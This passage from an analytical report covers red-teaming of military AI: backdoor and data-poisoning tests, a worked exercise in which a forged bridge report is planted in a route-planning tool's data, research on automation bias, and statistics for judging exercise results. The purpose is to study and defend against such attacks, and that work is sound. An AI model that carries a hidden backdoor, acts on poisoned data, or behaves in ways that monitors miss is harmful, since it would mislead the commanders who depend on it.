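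The organisers have to test the planted fault before play starts. Suppose that in the test a backdoored model gives the planted answer to 48 of 50 questions that contain the trigger and to 1 of 50 that do not. If the staff then notices nothing during play, the organisers know that the staff missed a working attack. Without the test, they could not rule out that the backdoor had failed. They should also use an isolated copy of the tool and label every false record in a way that players cannot see, so that no false records end up in the real database afterwards.

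A staff exercise with corrupted data or tampered models can measure how well the staff detects and handles a poisoned tool, but not how likely an enemy is to poison one.

### The AI Integrity proposal

Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises that would test that likelihood, and take the 1997 US exercise Eligible Receiver as their precedent. The exercises would target the companies that build the most advanced AI models rather than military headquarters, but the armed forces are customers of those companies.

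The programme would have two parts. In the first, teams from the US intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' training data, computers and development systems. In the second, specialist security firms would start with some level of access and try to sabotage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Banerjee and Aarne separate the two because few teams are good at both. This makes staffing easier, but nobody tests whether the access gained in the first part would be enough for the attacks in the second. The agency teams might reach a database that is useless for poisoning, while the firms assume access that no intruder could obtain. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving the firms only the access that the agency teams gained.

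One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts. The detailed results would be secret, but the companies would share anonymised lessons.

The attacks on models would target replicas of the training system, since an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. The attackers would begin with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and lose some of these advantages in each round. The rounds would show how much protection a company needs to stop the attack. Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that a replica is realistic enough.

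They also admit that they do not know how to red-team the poisoning of pre-training data. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Later stages may erase the planted behaviour, so a team would have to continue training through to the finished model to tell whether its attack mattered. A developer who could not remove the poison from a real model might have to start again, at a cost that Banerjee and Aarne call financially catastrophic.

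The gap matters because filtering may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A filter that caught 99.9% of such documents would force the attacker to plant a thousand times as many, or 250,000. By their calculation, that would be only 0.00029% of the training text of a model with 5 trillion parameters. The calculation assumes that 250 documents getting past the filter would be enough for a model almost 400 times as large as any tested.

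Armed forces can more easily test a later stage, in which an army trains a finished model further on its own reports. The army controls that data, and the extra training is much shorter than the original training. A red team could poison a copy of the reports, repeat the extra training, and check whether the backdoor survives in the tool officers use.

### A worked exercise: the bridge report

Suppose a division headquarters sends fuel and ammunition to its brigades by road. A language-model tool searches stored field reports and recommends a route for each convoy. The west road takes three hours, while the east road takes five and passes woods where enemy raiders are hiding.

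Red wants the convoys to take the east road. It has stolen one engineer unit's password, so it can file reports but cannot alter the model. It falsely reports that a bridge on the west road can no longer carry more than 20 tonnes, and a loaded fuel truck weighs 30 tonnes. The organisers tested the report beforehand on a copy of the tool, which recommended the east road in 46 of 50 runs with the report and in 3 of 50 without it.

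| Time | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | The tool works normally and recommends the west road. | The staff's usual performance |
| 08:00 | The false report enters the store. | Whether anyone checks new reports |
| 09:00 | The tool recommends the east road and cites the bridge report. The first heavy convoy is due to leave. | Whether anyone opens the report or calls the engineers |
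| 10:00 | A clerk adds a zero to a fuel request by mistake, and the tool recommends an absurdly large delivery. | Whether the staff takes an ordinary error for an attack |
| 11:00 | A military policeman at the bridge reports that two 60-tonne tank transporters have just crossed. The message goes to the traffic desk, not to the officer who uses the tool. | Whether the two desks compare notes |
| 12:00 | If nobody has seen the conflict, the next convoy's commander asks why the trucks are taking the long way. | Whether a direct question is enough |
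| 13:00 | The engineers say that they never filed the report. The staff must decide what to do with the tool. | The decision to withdraw it |
| 14:00 | The staff plans the remaining convoys in whichever way it has chosen. | The cost of the decision |
| 15:00 | Technicians remove the report and find no others. The tool then recommends an unusual route that is in fact the best one. | Whether the staff accepts good advice again |
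| 16:00 | The organisers explain what they planted. | |

At 11:00 the staff knows only that the engineers and the policeman disagree. The engineers might have made a mistake, or the policeman might have been at another bridge. At 13:00 the staff learns from a call that somebody has used the engineers' account and may have filed other reports. Removing one report takes minutes, but the staff does not yet know how many it has to remove.

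Suppose 12 convoys still have to leave, and the staff estimates how many would fail to arrive on time under each option.

| Option | No other false reports | More false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool as before | 0 | 4 |
| Use it, but confirm each route with someone on the road | 1 | 2 |
| Withdraw it and plan by hand | 3 | 3 |

If p is the probability that there are more false reports, the expected number of failures is 4p if the staff use the tool as before, 1 + p if they confirm each route, and 3 if they withdraw the tool. Confirming each route therefore gives fewer expected failures than using the tool as before when p is above one third, and always fewer than withdrawal. If jamming makes confirmation impossible, the staff should withdraw the tool only when p is above three quarters.

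These answers depend on how well the staff plans by hand. If practice cut the failures in manual planning from three to one, withdrawing the tool would be the best option once p passed 25%. The kind of failure matters too. If confirming the routes makes one convoy late and misses one ambush, a commander who considers an ambushed convoy as bad as three late ones should, with the original figures, confirm the routes once p passes 11% and withdraw the tool once it passes 67%. A staff will not do this arithmetic while trucks are waiting, so it helps to agree beforehand on who may withdraw the tool and on what evidence.

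### What to record

- **Time to suspicion.** This runs from the first corrupted advice, at 09:00, to the moment when anyone questions it aloud or in writing. Starting the clock at 08:00 would blame the staff for an hour in which the tool gave no bad advice.
- **Time to diagnosis.** A staff may suspect the tool quickly but blame a software update.
- **Who noticed, and how.** A lucky phone call and a routine check can take equally long, but only the check is likely to work next time.
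- **Harm before the decision**, such as the number of convoys sent past the woods.
- **False alarms.** These include treating the clerk's extra zero as an attack and withdrawing a tool that works.
- **Performance without the tool**, in speed and in errors. The organisers should measure this on a normal day as well, since the staff may plan badly at 14:00 simply because it is tired.
- **Return of trust.** The record should show whether the staff used the good advice at 15:00 and how long it spent checking it.

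Some staffs will never notice the false report. Organisers should still count them, because leaving them out makes detection look faster than it was. If three staffs notice after one, two and three hours and a fourth never does, the average for those three is two hours, but the median for all four is two and a half.

Other staffs should play the same day of the scenario without the false report. If 7 of 10 staffs question the tool with the report and 5 of 10 question it without, much of the apparent detection is general suspicion. Players who know they are in an exercise about corrupted data will be more suspicious than they would be in a war.

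False alarms matter more in war, when tampering may be rarer than in exercises. Suppose a staff raises the alarm on 80% of days with tampering and on 10% of days without it. If the organisers of an exercise tamper with the tool on half the days, 89% of the alarms are correct. If an enemy tampers with it on one day in 50, only 14% are correct. A staff that did very well in exercises could therefore find that most of its wartime alarms are false, and might stop raising them.

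### How people treat a machine's advice

Two opposite errors could decide the outcome of the bridge exercise. Automation bias would lead the staff to keep the convoys on the east road after the policeman's call. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable, would lead them to ignore the good route at 15:00.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked for both among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 young people with university experience from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.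 The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. For the comparison below, the researchers used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

| Share of rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The study's count of 516 such rounds is close to the 524 or so expected from 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice. About half of those rounds would have contained wrong advice, so cadets who received wrong advice followed it about 8% of the time, and the public about 18%. The study's statistical model, which uses only rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures.

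The same reasoning implies that cadets rejected about 89% of correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The 44% figure is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

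The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but it is unclear why. They had more training with AI, but they also took the test three years later and recognised the aircraft better in practice rounds. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

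The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible when errors are accidental, but it could help an attacker, because a backdoored model will normally have passed its tests.

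*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in which a team of students on a course for senior army staffs planned operations in the Pacific. The team had Donovan, a planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the very start, but as soon as they allowed it, the players asked it for a solution. The team built on its plan, which looked sound but ignored the limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised that the plan was flawed, yet one of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

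Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It comes from one team and a model that is now well out of date, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The players' behaviour is less likely to have changed, because a plausible first draft is convenient whether a person or a model wrote it. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before asking the AI, and to break models during training to see how they fail.

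Officers may find it even harder to notice what a tool leaves out. In another exercise that month, student strategists wrote proposals for the American response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of the proposals mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the AI. A human facilitator noticed the omission. The West Point test could not measure such errors, because every piece of AI advice gave an answer to accept or reject. An exercise could measure them by making the tool leave one important report out of its summaries.

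Other research found too little trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a detailed replica of a real targeting tool in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause great collateral damage. Adding explanations to the tool's recommendations reduced the aversion. In simulations of decisions to use lethal force, run for the Australian Army Research Centre, people did not necessarily give the AI's data any weight.

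The differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A cadet could check an aircraft against a guide in seconds, while the War College team needed half an hour to find the fault in its plan. Approving a strike that may kill civilians also gives people a strong reason to doubt any adviser. If so, automation bias will be worst when the advice is complicated but looks routine, as with a supply plan, and aversion will be worst for decisions to kill. No study has compared the two kinds of task using the same officers and the same tool.

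All of this research tested mistaken advice or ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. People catch random errors when they are absurd, but an attacker can choose an error that looks reasonable, save it for a busy hour, and forge a second report to support it. Explanations might also work differently in an attack. In the bridge exercise, the tool cites the engineers' report to explain its advice, which makes the false route more convincing to anyone who does not call the engineers. The 8% from West Point is therefore probably too low for a skilled attack. An attacker could also exploit aversion by letting staff discover one obvious fake so that they abandon a useful tool.

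### Detection, repair and redeployment

A staff that withdraws a tool needs to know when the tool will be available again. The time estimates by Zhang and colleagues at RAND fit into a three-stage cycle.

| Stage | What the defender does | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices that something is attacking the AI | Highly variable |
| Repair | Develops a software fix, countermeasures and new procedures | Days to weeks |
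| Redeployment | Sends out the software | Hours |
| | Trains people in the new procedures | Weeks |

A staff can shorten the first stage by checking the AI's work. Suppose a tool makes 60 recommendations a day and an attack corrupts 1 in 100. A staff that checks five a day at random will take 20 days on average to reach a corrupted one, and a staff that checks 20 a day will take five. Checking the most important recommendations can help more than checking a larger number. If the enemy wants to do serious harm, all the corrupted advice might fall among the six most important recommendations each day, and five checks a day among those six would then find a case in about two days. Checking recommendations will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger the enemy has not yet used.

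If the repair takes ten days, the better choice of checks cuts the whole cycle from about 30 days to 12, before any retraining of staff. Faster programming could save at most the ten days of repair.

RAND's repair estimate fits some attacks better than others. Zhang and colleagues studied changes to a model's inputs, and thought it often trivial to update a model against one known example. The bridge report is even easier to fix, because deleting it removes the fault. Poisoned weights are harder to repair. Engineers have to find the altered records, retrain the model without them and check that the behaviour has gone. They may also struggle to tell whether a planning tool is working properly. According to an article from the Army War College, people can, at least in principle, verify a classifier's identification of a vehicle and retrain the model if it is wrong. Checking a generative model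 that helps plan operations is a different challenge, because there is no single right plan to compare its output with.

A week-long exercise is long enough for detection, withdrawal and perhaps the delivery of new software, but not for the repair or the training. The organisers can pause the exercise, announce that two weeks have passed and give the staff a repaired model. In some runs the repair should have failed, so that the staff has a reason to test the model before trusting it. Zhang and colleagues also recommend support teams that can respond quickly to threats against AI systems. Such a team should take part in the exercise under its normal working conditions. This can reveal delays that are easy to remove, such as a duty officer not knowing the team's telephone number.

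### Troops who attack a model themselves

Public accounts of troops attacking a model are rare. The best candidate is Defence Cyber Marvel, a competition run by Britain's Army Cyber Association. The British Army's *Global cyber competition secures and strengthens key relationships* describes the third edition, held in Tallinn in 2024 with 41 teams and a thousand participants from 17 nations. The tasks included building and training AI to help commanders make decisions, but the article does not mention attacks on AI.

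The evidence for these exercises comes from Advai, a British company that took part. *Advai's Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities* (Carruthers, 2024) describes a scenario that included a captured enemy laptop. The laptop held models for recognising faces and objects, which the enemy could use to identify allied bases and equipment, and the teams had to turn the models to their own advantage. In an on-stage demonstration, Captain Abbygayle Kirtley used Advai's method to compute an overlay for a live video that stopped a model from recognising members of the audience.

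The laptop is a realistic way to give a team full knowledge of an enemy's model. The scenario suggests that teams attempted an attack, but Carruthers does not report what they tried or how many succeeded, so there are no results to compare with laboratory figures. Officers watched an attack on a model, but the demonstration changed the image inside the computer, which is much easier than fooling an enemy's camera from the outside. Advai also has a commercial interest, since it sells testing for this weakness.

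Accounts of later exercises add little. In *Singapore's Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026), Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF) describes the fifth Defence Cyber Marvel, held from 9 to 13 February 2026, as training in cyber defence. The Royal Signals' *Cyber warfare is not a future risk, but a present reality* (2026) reports that teams faced challenges in AI, quantum technologies and simulated cyberattacks, but does not explain what the AI challenge was. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November 2026 exercise used AI agents for offensive cyber training. The attackers used these agents as tools and did not target them.

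## What exercise results show about preparedness

Suppose a brigade staff spots a poisoned planning tool during an exercise and finishes the day without losing a convoy. This shows that one staff dealt with one attack on one day, which is not enough evidence for its army to claim that it is ready for attacks on its AI. Exercises can support four claims about preparedness, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

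| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A weakness exists | An attack that works repeatedly, and a comparison without the attack |
| The weakness matters to the mission | The complete system doing a realistic task, with and without the attack |
| The unit can cope | Ordinary soldiers who get no special warning, notice the attack or work around it, and finish the task |
| The force is ready | Several units, chosen at random, that can cope, and enough repair teams to help every unit at once |

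A real weakness in a model can have little effect on a battle. Suppose a camouflage pattern makes a drone's detector miss trucks on 80% of passes instead of 10%. If the artillery also has radar, it may still hit 17 of 20 convoys, compared with 18 without the pattern. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not track its performance in operations. A low error rate can also hide a serious weakness. A supply tool that is wrong 1% of the time would pass most accuracy tests, but it could ruin an offensive if the errors all concern fuel for the leading brigade. SABER's scoring, which uses a vehicle's speed or a drone's completed missions, addresses the second claim, and staff measures such as time to suspicion address the third.

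The fourth claim is the hardest to support. If an army with 60 battalions tests five at random and all five cope, as many as 26 of the 60 could still be unable to cope, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the army picks its five best battalions, the result is almost no evidence about the other 55. Battalions also share software, so an enemy who poisons a detector that all 60 use attacks them all at once, and the specialists who helped the five tested battalions could not help all 60 at the same time.

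Few public statements about readiness for attacks on AI are as careful as one about cyber defence from the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E reported that it had too little data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems for US cyber operations, could keep working under cyberattack.

### No successes in 30 attempts

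One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, but a run of failures is harder to interpret. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that 30 in a row fail is

(1 − p)³⁰.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, or about 10%.

If an attack's true success rate were above 10%, 30 straight failures would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of straight failures gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate, so an army needs about 300 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 1%.

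A 10% success rate may be enough for an enemy. At the exact bound of 9.5%, an enemy who makes 20 independent attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound is also higher if the 30 attempts were not independent runs of a single attack.

| How the 30 failures came about | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 independent runs of one attack | 10% |
| Five runs of each of six attacks | 45% for any one of the six |
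| Ten runs on each of three days, when the day's light decides the result | 63% |

In the second case, the 10% bound still holds for an enemy who picks one of the six attacks at random. An enemy who knows which attack works best will use it, and the exercise tried that attack only five times. In the third case, the ten runs on each day repeat a single result, so the army has effectively made only three attempts.

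Exercise results cover only the attacks that were tried. Three hundred failed attacks with printed patterns, for example, don't show whether a model has a backdoor. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, says that testing a model against every possible trigger is intractable. It suggests building a monitor that watches for drops in the model's performance. Testers then use a simulated backdoor to make the model fail and check that the monitor notices. This is sensible, but it suits backdoors that degrade the model's performance generally. A backdoor that hides one type of launcher on one afternoon might never lower performance enough for the monitor to notice.

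### The gaps DARPA listed

In March 2025, Bastian listed four gaps in the Pentagon's ability to attack its own AI, under the headings of people, processes, places and technology.

- No organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams.
- There were no procedures, shaped by operational experience, for combining several methods into one attack on an AI system.
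- There was no testing ground where a red team could combine cyber, physical and digital attacks on AI.
- Red teams lacked adequate tools and techniques for attacking AI in operational conditions.

Bastian also compared AI with ordinary cybersecurity, where Pentagon testing has six phases. The testing begins with understanding the requirements and ends with an adversarial assessment, in which a red team attacks the system as an enemy would. For AI, the slides show only three phases, ending with a search for vulnerabilities in isolation.

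DARPA had a reason to stress the gaps, since Bastian was introducing a programme to fill them, but the Pentagon's own testers had reached much the same view two months earlier. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to test major weapons against new technologies, including AI.

The written guidance has improved. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect three months before Bastian's presentation. Such manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February, and its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems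 Guidebook* (2025), which lists adversarial testing among its methods, followed in September. Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (March 2026) reported new procedures for cyber testing across all the department's systems.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the Department of Defense to write a security policy for AI that covers threats such as model tampering and prompt injection. The act also sets up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models.

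A manual can require tests that testers lack the staff or equipment to carry out. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still calls for sustained investment in equipment that can imitate AI-enabled threats, and for advanced training for testers. DOT&E also wants more and better-connected open-air range space. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, which found that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E. According to Legis1's summary of the same report, staff cuts had limited the office's capacity to oversee testing across 173 weapons programmes.

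SABER's contractors are building the tools and should also help develop the missing procedures. The shortage of people may have worsened since Bastian listed it.

### Missing measures of accuracy

Umpires and commanders need to know how accurate an AI system will be in the conditions they face. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for CSIS, Kuntz (2025) found no indication that the Pentagon had department-wide metrics to inform decisions in the field, in the command centre or in war games, though individual programmes sometimes had excellent metrics.

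Separate metrics become a problem when two systems are used in the same game. Suppose one programme reports the share of video frames in which its detector finds a tank, and another reports the share of tanks it finds during a flight. An umpire can't tell from these figures which system is better or how the two would perform together. Kuntz thinks the Pentagon's general principles don't help either. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but nobody can use those words to predict how many targets a system will get wrong.

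Kuntz proposes that a few senior commanders, including those for the Indo-Pacific, Europe and special operations, compete with a reorganised version of the Pentagon's central AI office to develop analytical tools. After a few years, the defence secretary would choose the better set. The commanders would also use war games equipped to record detailed data to test new ways of fighting with AI.

Kuntz wrote that the department "does not appear" to be developing such tools, but an outsider without access to classified work cannot be sure. The assessment framework that Congress ordered could meet part of the need. It would help war games much more if it measured accuracy under attack as well as on ordinary test data. For example, if a detector finds 95% of tanks in peacetime but only 30% when they are under an adversarial net, the umpires' tables should include both rates.

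### How exercises in 2025 and 2026 used AI

Many public accounts of recent exercises mention AI, nearly always as a tool the participants used. None of the accounts in this survey describes an attack on the participants' own models.

On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran Frontlines of Rasputitsa, its first war-game experiment with AI. Language models acted as umpire, adviser and player. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. When the AI played the whole game alone, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When it helped human players, it explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. It improved markedly once the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format. The experiment examined the AI's own mistakes. A natural next step would be to tamper with the rules file, since a corrupted umpire would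 distort the results for both sides.

Crossed Swords is an annual cyber exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The 2025 edition ran from 27 October to 7 November with 240 participants (New Hampshire National Guard, 2025). In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky (2025) explain that its staffs planned first without AI and then with openly available language models that searched the exercise documents. The models produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours, but it took an expert to spot errors and gaps. The AI probably looked more useful than it was because the staffs had already worked through the problem once. The exercise would also have suited a poisoning test, since the organisers controlled the documents and could have added a false one.

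Teige (2026) reported in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* that AI agents served as attack tools in the 2026 edition, which ran from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month, probably the same one.

Armies mostly use AI in exercises to assist staff. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* describes the US Army's V Corps using the Maven Smart System as a "digital spotter" in Warfighter Exercise 26-03. In July 2026, the Army tried an experimental planner called COA-GPT at Fort Irwin (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026). The French Army planned to test Berthier, its own language model for staff officers, in a NATO exercise in June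 (Ruitenberg, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, 2026). Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* describes a similar use of AI agents.

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia in an Arctic crisis game against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that the AI kept up steady pressure and forced the allies to make hard choices. Experts on Russia found it too rational, and it never made a nuclear threat. Wolfe states that the game did not evaluate NATO's decision-making, so its results support none of the four claims about preparedness.

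The role of AI in the largest of these events is unclear. More than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations took part in Locked Shields 2026, according to NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Participants writing for the software company Dynatrace mention a joint AI research team at a related event in which 16 teams faced about 6,000 cyberattacks, but do not explain what the AI team did.

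Few other public events come closer to testing readiness. The drone-swarm game included only paper attacks on blue's models, participants in AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 discussed AI as a defence for ordinary networks, and SABER attacks real systems but publishes no results.

Armed forces may well have attacked their own models in classified exercises, and they would be unlikely to mention this in a press release. Although the survey is good evidence of what the public can know, it therefore cannot reliably show what armies have practised.

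Armies use attacks they understand against their own troops in training. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* reports on a US Army red team that jammed American units during the 2026 Ivy Mass exercise in Colorado. The lessons will influence tactics and purchases. A team that can disrupt a brigade's radios could also feed false reports to the brigade's planning tool.

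### Eligible Receiver 97

Cybersecurity went through a similar stage in the 1990s. In June 1997, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held Eligible Receiver 97, a no-notice exercise in which a red team from the National Security Agency played hackers working for North Korea. The team could use only publicly available tools and techniques. Within days it had broken into Pentagon computers, including systems at the Pacific Command headquarters. It could disrupt them and send false messages, and few of the defenders realised what was happening.

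The red team's success was more convincing because it used only tools that anyone could download. This implied that many groups with similar skill could do the same. If the team had used secret government software, officials could have replied that no ordinary enemy had it. But if the team had failed, the limit on its tools would have made the failure weak evidence of security.

The exercise also included attacks on electricity and emergency telephone services, which the organisers only simulated because real ones would have been illegal and dangerous. The team described what it could do, and umpires accepted that it would work. Critics such as the writer George Smith objected that officials made alarming claims about the power grid while keeping the details secret, so outsiders could not check them. That criticism is fair for the grid but much weaker for the military networks, because the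 team actually entered those.

Real events soon supported the finding. In February 1998, two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice broke into a series of US military computers through a known flaw. The Pentagon set up a joint task force for network defence that December. Eligible Receiver had shown that weaknesses existed and that several headquarters could not cope when those weaknesses were attacked. No comparable public exercise has shown the same for military AI.

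### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a war game and live exercise that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. US Joint Forces Command held it in July and August 2002 to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the red force, which represented a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that blue could not intercept them. When blue's fleet approached and demanded surrender, red struck first with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

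The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They then told the red force to switch on or move air defences so that the blue force could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper stopped commanding the red force when he found the organisers were overruling his orders. He complained that the exercise had become scripted and feared that the Pentagon would send troops to war with ideas the exercise had not really tested.

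The organisers had reasons to continue the exercise. Thousands of live troops were due to carry out landings and parachute drops on fixed dates, and most of the new ideas concerned later stages of the campaign. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that it was better to revive the lost forces and get nearly two more weeks of experiments than to stop on the first day. Some participants also argued that the simulation had treated the fleet unfairly by placing it too close to shore and handling its missile defences badly. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, the deputy commander of Joint Forces Command, denied that anyone had rigged the result.

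Refloating the ships was reasonable, since the troops needed their training. The restrictions on red are harder to defend, because they made blue's victory weak evidence that it could beat an unrestricted opponent. Joint Forces Command later accepted in its own report that these restrictions had scripted the outcome. If the simulation misrepresented the missile defences, the organisers could have corrected it and let red attack again.

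The organisers of an exercise with AI will face the same choice if red poisons the planning tool on the first morning and the staff has four days of training left. They can restore the tool and continue, but they should report the first morning as a defeat, report the later results separately, and list every restriction they placed on red after the attack.

### Secrecy, cost and fear of failure

Secrecy is useful because publishing a pattern that defeats a detector would give it to every enemy. But publishing only some results can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time. A trial of 30 runs will then show no successes 21% of the time. If four units each run such a trial and the army publishes only the best result, the chance that it reports no successful attacks rises to 62%. An army could reduce the problem by publishing how many trials it held, how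 many kinds of attack it tried and who chose them, while keeping the methods secret.

A red team can test a printed pattern in an afternoon, but poisoning takes far longer, so exercises will tend to include too many patterns and too little poisoning. Simulation is cheaper than live testing, and DOT&E supports it because nobody can stage every combat situation live. However, the office wants statistical comparisons between the simulation's predictions and physical tests.

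Fear of failure can bias an exercise even if everyone is honest. A commander may worry that staff will look incompetent if they are deceived, a programme manager may fear losing funds, and a company may fear losing a contract. Any of them might ask for a day's warning or ask the red team to leave out its strangest attack. Each request can sound reasonable, but together they can remove most of what the exercise was meant to test.

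An independent red team helps because the system's owners do not choose the attacks or edit the report. The team also needs skill, because a weak one will produce reassuring results whoever employs it. ExecutiveGov reports that DOT&E's office took part in more than 50 cyber assessments in fiscal 2018 and found a gap between the abilities of the Pentagon's red teams and those of advanced adversaries. Organisers can check a team's skill by first having it attack an unprotected copy of the system.

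Unannounced attacks, like those in Eligible Receiver, show how people behave when they are not expecting trouble. The organisers might tell a staff that an attack will come within the next six months, then measure how often the staff raises false alarms during weeks with no attack. A few trusted people need to know the plan so that they can stop the exercise if a real emergency begins, and the false data must never reach live weapons.

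**Retests after repair** already have an official model in cybersecurity. HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of Pentagon budget text, describes "Find-Fix-Verify" efforts alongside cyber assessments during major exercises, and says DOT&E is expanding its capacity to assess AI. A retest of an AI system should include a variation of the original attack. Suppose a pattern fools a detector in 12 of 20 passes before the repair and 1 of 20 afterwards, but a redrawn version still succeeds in 11 of 20. The developer has then blocked one version of the attack without fixing the weakness, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

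Retesting also needs to continue after the system enters service. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended continuous testing through training and operations. This suits machine learning especially well because each retraining can make earlier results out of date.
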